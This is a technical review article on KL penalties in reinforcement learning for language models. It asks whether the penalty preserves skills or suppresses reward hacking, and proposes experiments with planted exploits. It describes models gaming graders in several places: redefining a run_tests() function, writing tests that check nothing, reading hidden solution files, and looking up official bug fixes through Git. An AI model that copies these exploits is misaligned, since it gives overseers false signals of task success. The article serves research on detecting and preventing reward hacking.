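# Does a KL penalty preserve skills or suppress reward exploits? Experimental designs that tell the two apart

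## Two explanations for the same penalty

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response or an action, a scoring procedure grades it, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model a policy because it assigns probabilities to the possible responses or actions in each situation. They have used the method to train programs that play video games and control robots, and it is now a standard late stage in building large language models, after the models have learned to predict text.

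The score is almost always a stand-in for something harder to measure. Chatbot developers want helpful answers, but people cannot judge every response generated during training. So the developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its output as the score. Developers of coding models want working software, but score the model's code with a suite of tests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) calls any such score a proxy reward. The true reward is the outcome the designers want. Training optimises only the proxy, and someone has to measure the true reward separately.

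With enough optimisation against a proxy reward, the proxy score and the true score diverge. To study this without the expense of human labelling, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the truth, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

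An exploit is a behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task. Much of the literature calls learning an exploit "reward hacking". The gaming rate is the share of responses that use an exploit, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether the denominator is all responses or only the rewarded ones.

### The anchored objective

The usual precaution is to tie the policy to its starting point. Instead of maximising the proxy reward alone, training maximises

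J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training, x is a prompt, y is a response, and r(x, y) is the proxy reward. E is the average over prompts and the responses π produces. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen model, usually the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning starts or an imitator of human demonstrations. The KL penalty is an anchor to π_ref, and β, which is zero or larger, sets its strength.

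KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

with the sum running over all possible responses, and the objective averages it over prompts. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so training code estimates the quantity from the policy's own output: at each token it takes the log-probability under the policy and subtracts the log-probability under the reference.

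Suppose the reference model gives some response a probability of 1%, and training raises it to 99% while shrinking the probabilities of all other responses in proportion. The KL divergence from the reference is then about 4.5 nats. If that response earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, expected reward rises by 0.98. The KL penalty is about 0.45 at β = 0.1, and about 0.0045 at β = 0.001, the value that *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

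The KL penalty depends on how probable a response is under the policy and the reference, not on whether it is an elegant proof or a sabotaged test file. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but does not control the direction. The penalty is also asymmetric, because it is large for new behaviour and small for dropping old behaviour. If a policy stops giving a response that the reference gave one time in ten, and spreads that probability proportionally over the other responses, the KL term is only about 0.1 nats. Some work on game-playing agents swaps the two distributions inside the KL term, which makes the penalty large for dropping old behaviour.

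### A lost skill and a rewritten test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Sources agree less about its purpose. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), introduces it because a policy may exploit the reward model's errors. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns instead that setting the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero allows catastrophic forgetting, the wholesale loss of earlier abilities.

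Skill retention means keeping abilities that the policy had before training or gained earlier in training. The best-known case is *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), in which a Minecraft agent first learned to imitate human players and then trained by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. Making one requires a long chain of items, from logs and planks through stone tools, furnaces and iron, and the agent earned reward for each item along the way. With a KL loss that kept it close to the frozen pretrained policy, the agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes and a diamond one in 2.5%. Without that loss, progress stalled after 100,000 of roughly 1.3 million planned episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

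According to the paper, the agent probably stalled because the updates made while it practised chopping wood overwrote what it knew about the later steps, which it had not yet needed. This is an inference from the stall, but Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, tested the same mechanism directly in another game, Montezuma's Revenge. Their agent had learned the rooms from Room 7 onward and then had to play from the first room. When they placed it in Room 7 at intervals during this training, its success rate there had fallen considerably before it first got back to the room on its own, a loss that, like the earlier stall, has little to do with reward exploits.

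The other benefit is exploit suppression, in which the anchor itself lowers the gaming rate. *Steering RL Training* (2025) gives an example of the gaming an anchor would need to suppress. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on LeetCode programming problems. The grader called a function named run_tests(), and a loophole let the model's own code redefine that function. Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. It learned the exploit within 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end about 79% of its responses to evaluation problems passed only the tests it had written for itself. Some of those tests returned without checking anything. With the loophole closed, the rate stayed near zero.

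They had left that loophole open on purpose, but ordinary training environments contain others by accident. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its coding agent used Git, the version-control system, to look up the official fix for a bug it was supposed to repair.

A KL penalty does not always help prevent a model from rewriting the grader, even though the starting model almost never does this. On a coding version of the number puzzle Countdown, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports hacking rates above 96% in every run that began from human demonstrations and then added KL regularisation. The paper's explanation is that gamed programs can reuse so many tokens and local patterns from the reference that their KL stays low.

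### Why a higher true score settles little

Suppose two training runs differ only in that one uses a KL penalty, and experimenters test both policies on 100 programming problems with a tamper-proof grader. The policy trained with the penalty solves 55 problems and the other solves 40. The penalty clearly helped, and it could have done so in at least three ways.

The unanchored policy's true score would be 40 under any of three explanations. It may have written a program for every problem without tampering with the tests, but lost the ability to solve 15 of them. Or it could still have solved all 55, but rewrote the tests on 15 of them instead. Or erratic updates may have kept it from ever learning the task as well as the anchored policy did, without any loss of skill or tampering.

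A KL penalty can also make optimisation steadier, an effect that is easy to overlook. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) provides a fairly clean example. Its controlled experiments used models trained from scratch, which had no pretrained skills to lose. Removing a KL term still made training collapse when reward was sparse, with errors growing over time. However, that term penalised divergence from the recent policy that had generated the data, not from a frozen reference, so the result applies to ordinary KL penalties only by analogy.

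Huang and colleagues used a frozen reference, the best checkpoint from an earlier stretch of training on mathematics. The reward was based on whether answers were correct, judged by the same standard in training and validation, but validation scores fell while training reward rose. Penalties up to β = 0.1 only delayed the decline. A penalty of β = 1.0 prevented it but also stopped the policy from learning. The decline can be explained without the policy exploiting a faulty grader. Huang and colleagues think the policy was collapsing onto a few solution patterns and discarding others that generalise better, which is close to forgetting.

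Skill loss and reward exploitation can also cause each other. A model that has forgotten how to solve a problem may be able to earn reward only by cheating, so a KL penalty that preserves the skill would lower the rate of cheating without acting on the exploit. An exploit can also displace the skill, because once it earns full reward, nothing rewards solving the problem honestly. Late in some of the runs in *Steering RL Training*, the model stopped supplying correct solutions alongside its rewritten tests and supplied only the rewritten tests. Exploit suppression must therefore mean the penalty's own effect on the exploit, beyond any reduction that comes from better-preserved skill.

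Even a lower gaming rate can be misleading, because a policy trained with the penalty may simply have changed less. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the true score depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point, and the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

Authors often credit the KL penalty with several effects at once. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses one to "help stabilize results, preserve fluency, and mitigate reward hacking". *SAGE* (2026) connects these effects causally, saying that weakening the penalty destabilises optimisation, which leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy. Either account may be right, but comparing final scores could not show whether it is.

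### What depends on the answer

Developers are already deciding whether to keep the KL penalty, which slows learning. Ackermann and colleagues point to recent language-model recipes that have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. They add that dropping it when the reward comes from a reward model or judge model risks reward hacking.

If the benefit is mostly retention, replay is one other way to get it. Replay mixes earlier data into training so that the policy keeps practising old skills. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a separate method for each job. They added a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, and mixed in updates on pretraining text to repair losses on public benchmarks such as reading comprehension and translation.

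In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) replayed a model's own past successes. With replay, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 41.3% single-attempt accuracy on competition mathematics, compared with 34.4% for standard training without replay or an anchor. In their comparisons, a KL penalty left more forgetting than replay did on mathematics, but on coding it preserved most of the range of problems that the starting model could solve. *CFA* (2026) instead applies the penalty on a separate, fixed set of inputs, so retention no longer depends on restraining the policy on the rewarded task.

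None of these substitutes obviously protects against exploits. A buffer of past successes contains whatever the grader accepted, so if the grader is faulty, replaying the buffer would train the policy on exploits as well as skills.

If the KL penalty helps mostly by suppressing reward exploits, removing it takes away a safeguard, and a developer who has checked only that old skills survive will not notice. The safeguard may be modest. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a bad proxy can do without repairing the proxy. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, restate a known result that, at the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, rewarded responses keep the reference policy's mix of honest and exploiting answers. A reference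 policy that already exploits the reward a little is therefore a poor anchor.

Four design elements help distinguish the two explanations. Experimenters can plant an exploit, a loophole they build so that they can detect each use of it, as in the test bed *Countdown-Code* (2026). They can compare anchored and unanchored policies at matched KL, meaning the same measured distance from the reference, so that a policy doesn't look better merely because it moved less. They can measure the intended outcome with a held-out true reward, a grader that training never optimises. They can also use ablations, which change one factor at a time, to separate forgetting from gaming by running the same training with the exploit open and closed, each time with and without the anchor.

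## What the mathematics predicts about anchors and exploits

The anchored objective has an exact solution, which is the policy that training would reach if it optimised perfectly and the network could represent any distribution over responses. No real run reaches this policy, but it is a useful baseline because it isolates the KL penalty's effect on exploits. Researchers can trace departures from it to the training process.

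### The exact optimum

Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. Training then maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

over all the ways of dividing a total probability of 1 among the responses. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation, which uses a Lagrange multiplier λ to enforce the total. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each response's probability is zero:

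r(y) − β( ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Both β and λ are the same for every response, so this rearranges to

ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant

Taking exponentials and restoring the prompt gives the optimum:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

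Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the KL-penalised optimum as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that β sets the strength of the update, which is modest when β is large and infinite when β = 0. With β = 0, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. So the penalty preserves some of the reference's variety whether or not the reward can be exploited.

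To see what happens to exploits, divide the formula for one response by the formula for another. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on training image generators, give the result:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [ π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] · exp( [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β )

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds between the responses are the same as in the reference, whatever β is. Let y₁ be an honest solution and y₂ a program that exploits the same tests to pass. If the reference writes 200 honest solutions for every exploit, the optimal policy does too. Li and colleagues restate this known result, and call training at this optimum a filter because shrinking β removes only the failures.

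The same rule also limits good behaviour, because an excellent response that is rare in the reference stays rare if it scores no higher than a mediocre one. He et al. treat this as a defect of a fixed reference.

### A worked example

Suppose that, on one prompt, the reference solves the problem honestly with probability 0.20, uses an exploit with probability 0.001, and fails with probability 0.799. Failure earns 0 and honest success earns 1. The table shows the exploit's probability at the optimum, as a share of all responses, for two penalty strengths. The last row is for a different prompt, which the model never solves honestly. There, the reference exploits with probability 0.001 and fails with probability 0.999.

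| Case | Reference | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit earns 1, the same as honest success | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Exploit earns 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 43% |
| Exploit earns 1, no honest solution | 0.1% | 0.7% | 96% |

When honest success and the exploit receive the same reward at β = 0.1, the weight of each is multiplied by e¹⁰, about 22,000. The weights become 4,405 for honest success, 22 for the exploit and 0.8 for failure, so the exploit ends at 0.5% of responses. Its share grows fivefold only because failures nearly disappear, and the share of honest solutions grows by the same factor.

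If the exploit earns an extra half point of reward, its factor becomes e¹⁵, its weight rises to 3,269, and it makes up 43% of responses. At β = 0.5, the same half point multiplies the exploit's odds relative to honest success by only e, about 2.7, and the exploit stays below 1% of responses.

On the unsolvable prompt, the only alternative to the exploit is failure, so the exploit doesn't need a higher reward than a correct solution would get. With a weak anchor, its probability rises to almost 1. The strong anchor holds it to 0.7%, which is exploit suppression in the strict sense, because the model had no skill on this prompt to preserve. But if the response with probability 0.001 under the reference had been a correct proof instead of an exploit, the same anchor would have held it to 0.7% too.

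By the odds formula, an exploit becomes as likely as a competing response when the penalty strength β equals their difference in reward divided by the natural logarithm of the competitor's odds in the reference. Honest success is 200 times as likely as the higher-reward exploit in the reference, so the two become equally likely at β = 0.5/ln 200, or about 0.09. On the unsolvable prompt, the exploit overtakes failure when β falls below about 0.14. Rarer exploits take over at a lower β, but only slightly lower, because the logarithm grows slowly. For an exploit a thousand times rarer on the unsolvable prompt, the crossing point is still about 0.07. DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001 is far below all these values, so at the optimum its penalty would do little except set the proportions of equally rewarded responses. Experiments are needed to determine whether any penalty strength blocks exploits while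 leaving room to learn.

Some training methods change the reference during the run. He et al. periodically replace it with a recent copy of the policy so that the penalty does not stall learning. If each stage reached its optimum, five stages at β = 0.5 would produce the same policy as one stage at β = 0.1, because the stages' reward factors multiply. Resetting the reference therefore makes the anchor weaker than β suggests. He et al. also apply the penalty only to the roughly 10% of samples whose reward looks most suspicious compared with the scores of two other reward models, arguing that only samples with a misleading reward need it.

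### How a pooled gaming rate can mislead

The gaming share on a prompt is the fraction of that prompt's rewarded responses that use an exploit. At the optimum, it is 0.001/0.201, or 0.5%, in the equal-reward example at every β. On the unsolvable prompt it is 100% at every β, because only exploits earn reward there.

Researchers often pool rewarded responses across prompts before calculating the gaming share, and this pooled share does change with β. Suppose a training set contains only these two prompts. Under the reference policy, nearly all rewarded responses come from the solvable prompt, and the pooled gaming share is 1%. At β = 0.1, the trained policy earns reward almost every time on both prompts, and the pooled share is 49%. At β = 0.5, it is 1.6%.

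Weakening the anchor does not change how strongly the policy prefers honest work to exploits where it can choose between them. But the policy now earns reward on a prompt where it used to fail, and only an exploit earns reward there. An experimenter who saw only the pooled figures might therefore wrongly conclude that weakening the anchor had taught the policy to prefer exploits to honest work.

Li and colleagues give the general formula. Let a be the reference's probability of an accepted response on a prompt and ρ the gaming share there. As β goes from very large to zero, the pooled share changes by

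−Cov(a, ρ) / E[a]

with the covariance and the average taken over prompts. The change is positive whenever gaming is more common on prompts that the reference rarely passes, which is what one would expect if models cheat mostly on problems they can't solve. In their own environment, this effect alone raised the pooled share by 0.057. Averaging the per-prompt shares avoids the artefact. That average says nothing about how often a user would meet an exploit, however, so an experimenter also needs the gaming rate among all responses.

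### Why real training leaves the optimum

Korbak and colleagues show that maximising the anchored objective is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to π*. But a neural network may only be able to approximate π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that at small β the approximation tends to be a policy that repeats a few accepted responses. A model that writes one token at a time can easily learn to repeat a single answer, and when β is small, any gain in the acceptance rate outweighs the penalty for moving away from the reference. Such a policy has lost most of the reference's abilities, despite a penalty meant to preserve them. It has also lost the reference's mix of honest and exploiting answers, because nearly all the probability goes to whichever response survives.

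*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that even the optimal policy tends to concentrate its probability when rewards are equal or the penalty is weak. This is unsurprising given the formula, because equal rewards leave any unevenness in the reference policy unchanged.

Even a small KL penalty can prevent total collapse onto bad responses. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models how the probability of bad responses changes during training with an error-prone verifier, the program that assigns reward. If the verifier accepts bad responses at a higher rate than good ones, training without a penalty drives the policy to produce only bad responses. Any β above zero prevents this, but the policy can still end up arbitrarily close to it.

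### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Li and colleagues tested how far ordinary training departs from the filter, using a task small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. The prompts were the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9, and each response was one of the 100 two-digit strings. The policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters.

For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong string, which served as the exploit. The experimenters varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from one, where each prompt had its own, to all 64. The verifier's error rate stayed the same because every prompt always had exactly one wrong answer that earned reward.

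Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from examples that made it good at some products and poor at others. About 3% of the training target demonstrated the exploits. Averaged over prompts, the resulting reference model gave the correct answer with probability 0.441 and had a gaming share of 0.128. Li and colleagues then trained it for 400 steps without a KL penalty and repeated each condition with ten random seeds.

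If training were a pure filter, the gaming share would have stayed at 0.128. Instead, it fell to 0.025 with the narrowest exploits, where true accuracy reached 0.974, and averaged 0.160 with the widest exploit, where accuracy reached only 0.840. The increase with the widest exploit is not reliable at this learning rate, because the ten runs ended anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56 and their median was below the starting value. At the next learning rate up, the gaming share rose in all ten runs with the wide exploit, by 0.60 on average, and still fell in all ten with the narrow ones. The pattern was similar under GRPO, a common method for language models that scores each sampled answer against others for the same prompt. The change in gaming share under GRPO ranged from −0.103 for the narrowest exploits to +0.663 for the widest.

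This happens because all the prompts share one set of parameters. A policy-gradient update raises the probability of responses that score above the prompt's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose the verifier accepts "17" as the answer to 6 × 7 but not to any of the other 63 prompts. Whenever the model answers "17" to one of those, the response scores below average, and the update makes "17" less likely. The update also changes the parameters that produce the answer to 6 × 7, so it tends to make "17" less likely there too. If the verifier accepts "17" for every prompt, all the updates make it more likely.

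For exact gradient training on N prompts, the rate of change is

d/dt ln π(y|x) = (1/N) Σ Cov[ r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′)) ]

The sum runs over all prompts x′, and the covariance is over the policy's responses y′ to each one. K measures how much an update that makes y′ more likely on prompt x′ also makes y more likely on prompt x. If every prompt had its own parameters, K would be zero between different prompts and only the term for x would remain.

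From this, Li and colleagues derive an approximate rule for when training makes a wrong answer more likely. It does so if, of the total probability the model gives that answer across the prompts, the fraction on prompts where the answer is accepted exceeds the policy's current pass rate. The total is weighted by how strongly the prompts influence one another. Because the pass rate rises during training, a wrong answer can become more likely early and less likely later. The rule captures only one influence on the gaming share, and Li and colleagues measured others about as large.

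To confirm that sharing was responsible, they gave each prompt its own copy of the same starting network. The effect of width, the number of prompts that accept the same wrong string, nearly vanished. Each doubling of width raised the gaming share by 0.002, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.021 when parameters were shared. Separate copies do not reproduce the filter exactly either, because plain gradient training favours whichever of two equally rewarded responses is already more common. A rare exploit can therefore lose ground to a common honest answer even without an anchor.

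Adding a KL penalty pulled the policy back towards the filter, as the mathematics requires. With the narrowest exploits, a penalty of β = 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 and moved the change in gaming share from −0.104 to 0.000. Even if the verifier had accepted every response, a gaming share of about 0.13 would have limited accuracy to about 0.87. So most of the lost accuracy came from exploits that unanchored training would have removed, and the rest came from responses that the verifier rejected. The anchor helps only if training without it would have led to a worse mix of successes than the reference's.

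A verifier's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a policy will game it. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that each stopped the verifier from accepting 64 wrong prompt-and-answer pairs. The first removed a single string that the verifier had accepted for every prompt, and the second removed a different string for each prompt. At the higher learning rate, the policy trained after the first repair was 38 percentage points more accurate than the one trained after the second.

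All of this comes from a tiny network that gives two-digit answers. The experimenters put the exploits into the starting model, whereas a large model might discover its own. A shared exploit here is the same string on every prompt, while a language model could word one trick in many ways. At the two highest learning rates, even the narrow exploits grew, so the sign of the effect depends on the size of the updates as well as the exploit.

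Evidence from language models is mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model without a KL penalty on 250 Python tasks whose original tests, about three per task, let some wrong programs through. The proportion of rewarded programs that failed a much larger set of tests was at its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow over 400 steps. The model already wrote the same wrong programs before training. Two other model families gave similar results, one flat and one declining. An audit in the first family confirmed that about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set were wrong, and had not failed only because its tests were stricter.

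This looks like inheritance from the reference, and it happened with β = 0, so a stable gaming share in an anchored run does not prove that the anchor kept it stable. The accidental errors in Zhang's tests are specific to each task, while in environments with planted exploits, such as *Countdown-Code*, one trick usually works across tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why some studies report inheritance and others amplification, but they have not tested this on language models.

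### Rewards with heavy tails

The reward so far has been bounded, which lets the anchor limit how much training can raise any response's probability. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no response's odds against another can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/β). Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards for this reason. Reward models that output an unrestricted score have no such limit, and the anchor can fail in a different way.

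Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the proxy's error. They consider the case where X is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed, then no matter how high the proxy-reward target or how small the KL budget, some policy exceeds the target within the budget.

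The proof uses a policy that makes extreme responses slightly more common. Suppose the chance that the reference produces a response scoring above t is 1/t³, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that raises this chance to 1% gains at least about 10 points of expected reward, with a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.15 nats. The reference scores above 100,000 once in 10¹⁵ responses. Raising that chance to 0.01% also gains about 10 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.0024 nats. With still rarer and more extreme responses, the policy can keep the same gain while the KL divergence becomes negligible.

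With a light tail the trick does not work. If the chance of scoring above t is e^(−t), each of those two changes requires about 10 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy very close to the reference can change the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. So if the true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and essentially the same true reward as the reference.

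This proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as only one family of high-scoring policies, and consider it more likely that in practice both the reward and the KL divergence would grow. They are more worried about training that caps the KL divergence or steers it towards a target. The closed-form optimum is no help here, because Z(x) is infinite under a heavy-tailed reward and the formula no longer defines a policy.

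The result also requires rewards that are unbounded, or at least large enough to behave that way. It therefore does not apply to many coding and mathematics environments, where a test suite returns 0 or 1. Reward models are vulnerable in principle, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of the problem in the two open models they examined. Scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from the reference for a gain of less than 0.03 points.

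Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true reward grow without bound. Yet Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors in real reward models depend on response quality, so the responses a reward model overrates most are also bad ones. This can lower true scores even when the errors are light-tailed.

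Other penalties close the heavy-tail loophole. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making a rare response much more common. The paper proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes capping how much any action's odds can rise. A bounded reward already imposes such a cap at the exact optimum.

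### Predictions an experiment could check

If an anchor helps mainly by preserving skills, it should help about as much when the exploit earns no reward. The unanchored policy should then fail problems that the reference policy could solve, even under a grader it cannot exploit. Gaming should rise mainly on prompts where the rate of honest solutions has already fallen, and replay should provide much of the same benefit as the anchor.

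If the anchor helps mainly by suppressing exploits, most of its benefit should disappear once the exploit no longer earns reward. The unanchored policy should still be able to solve the problems it had been cheating on. At a fixed β, raising the exploit's reward from 1 to 1.5 should increase gaming on prompts that the model can solve, and strengthening the anchor should reverse the increase. If the anchor only preserved skills, there would be no reason to expect this reversal near the value of β at which, by the odds formula, the exploit and a genuine solution are equally likely.

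Changing the reference gives a more distinctive test. In the equal-reward example, if the exploit becomes ten times as common in the reference by replacing failures, leaving honest skill unchanged, the gaming share under a converged anchored policy should rise from 0.5% to about 5%. Adding the anchor should also increase gaming where unanchored training would have reduced an exploit below its reference rate, as with the narrow exploits in the multiplication test.

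## Environments with planted exploits

Testing these predictions requires counting exploits, which is hard in ordinary training. Nobody has a complete list of a reward's flaws, and the people or judge models reading the output will miss some exploits. When experimenters plant the flaw themselves, a program can check every response for it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) defines this check as a function h(obs, a), which equals 1 if action a, taken after observation obs, triggers an exploit on the designers' list, and 0 otherwise.

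Checking every response also reveals when gaming begins, which helps to show whether skill loss caused the gaming or followed from it. Honest skill should fall before gaming rises if the policy cheats because it has forgotten how to solve the problems, and afterward if the exploit displaces the skill.

Papers define the onset of reward hacking differently. *Steering RL Training* counts a run as hacked once gamed responses outnumber correct ones in a training step. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) requires at least half of all responses to be gamed. A policy with 40% gamed responses and 30% correct ones meets the first definition but not the second.

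### What a planted exploit needs

The exploit should be rare in the starting model. Otherwise a KL penalty toward that model helps preserve the exploit, and the experiment will find little suppression even if the penalty would work well on a model that rarely used the exploit at the start. The LeetCode environment in *Steering RL Training*, where the model can redefine the grader's run_tests() function, meets this requirement with a starting exploit rate of 0.09%.

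In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, write access to the test function. Both models tried to rewrite it in a large share of responses from the first step. Most attempts failed because the new tests contained real assertions that the models' own solutions could not pass. Wu and Tang call this failed hacking, but a model that interpreted the prompt as a request for tests would behave the same way. After about step 25, the models switched to tests that only printed messages, which is harder to explain as a misinterpretation of the prompt.

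Many finished models would also make poor references, because they already use exploits. Roth and colleagues wrapped text games such as Wordle and Battleship in a mock file system and planted four kinds of exploit in it, including a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's code. They tested twelve models on 21 games without training them further. Each trajectory was three games in a row, and the models used an exploit in 17% of trajectories on average, with rates ranging from 8.5% to 28.5%. Some of this may be curiosity, since just reading the hidden solution file counts as an exploit. In a separate experiment, explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate, but not to zero.

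The exploit must also be common enough to appear during training. In the LeetCode environment, each training step samples 256 responses, so at the starting rate an exploit or an attempt at one appears about once every four steps. If these were a thousand times rarer, a 200-step run would probably produce none.

Besides a low starting rate, slow learning can also be an obstacle. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems, varying the hyperparameters, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts allowed. The models learned to game the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

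A low gaming rate under an anchor is informative only if the same training without the anchor produces a high one. Gaming was already low in EleutherAI's runs without an anchor, so if those runs had included one, the low rate might have been wrongly attributed to it. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models do not readily generalise a tendency to cheat from one problem to another. The variety of exploits may also have kept gaming low, because in the multiplication experiments exploits grew less readily when fewer prompts shared them.

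Many of the "hacks" that EleutherAI did record were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak grader missed. Counting every response that passes a weak grader and fails a strong one therefore overstates how often the model exploits the grader. Deng and colleagues guard against this in a second environment, where a program earns full reward if it passes the examples printed in the prompt. They count a program as a hack only if it passes all of those examples and none of the other tests. This rule probably misses some real exploits, because a program that hard-codes the examples can pass another test by luck.

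Finally, the exploit must not be a reasonable reading of the instructions. The LeetCode prompt mentions only that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, with no suggestion that the model should write it. A correct solution always earns full reward, so the model never has to choose between following the prompt and scoring well. At evaluation, *Steering RL Training* replaced the function's name with others, such as verify_answer, to check that the model had not just learned to define run_tests() by rote.

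The researchers also tried a more detailed prompt to rule out a misunderstanding of what the function should do. The model still learned the exploit, but used it in only about 21% of responses, compared with 79% under the standard prompt. This was a single run, but misunderstanding may account for some of the 79%.

### Correct answers that also tamper

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, developed the LeetCode environment further and defined five categories of response:

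| Category | Replaces run_tests() | Passes its own tests | Passes the real tests | Earns full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Correct, attempted hack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward hack | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attempted hack | Yes | No | Either | No |
| Incorrect | No | – | No | No |

The 79% gaming rate in *Steering RL Training* counts only reward hacks, in which the model replaced the tests without solving the problem. In another 14% of responses, the model solved the problem but still replaced the tests, so it tampered with the tests in about 93% of responses.

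An anchor could lower the gaming rate without suppressing the exploit. If it restored some of the model's coding skill but left the tampering rate at 93%, some reward hacks would become correct answers with an attempted hack, and the gaming rate would fall well below 79%. An anchor that suppressed the exploit would lower the tampering rate itself. An experimenter who wants to measure suppression should therefore report the share of all responses that tamper, as well as the share that succeed only by tampering.

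Tampering can spread even when training never rewards a reward hack. In one set of runs, the researchers used perfect labels to remove every reward hack from the updates. Attempted hacks still increased, and the final gaming rate was 0.9%.

Counting every replaced function as a hack can overstate gaming, because some models write sensible tests of their own. Deng and colleagues count a correct answer as a hack only if its tests accept a placeholder program that just returns 0, reject the reference solution, or are strictly weaker than the real tests. Under this rule, the gaming rate for the same set of responses could be anywhere between 79% and 93%, so rates from different papers are not directly comparable even when the environments are nearly the same.

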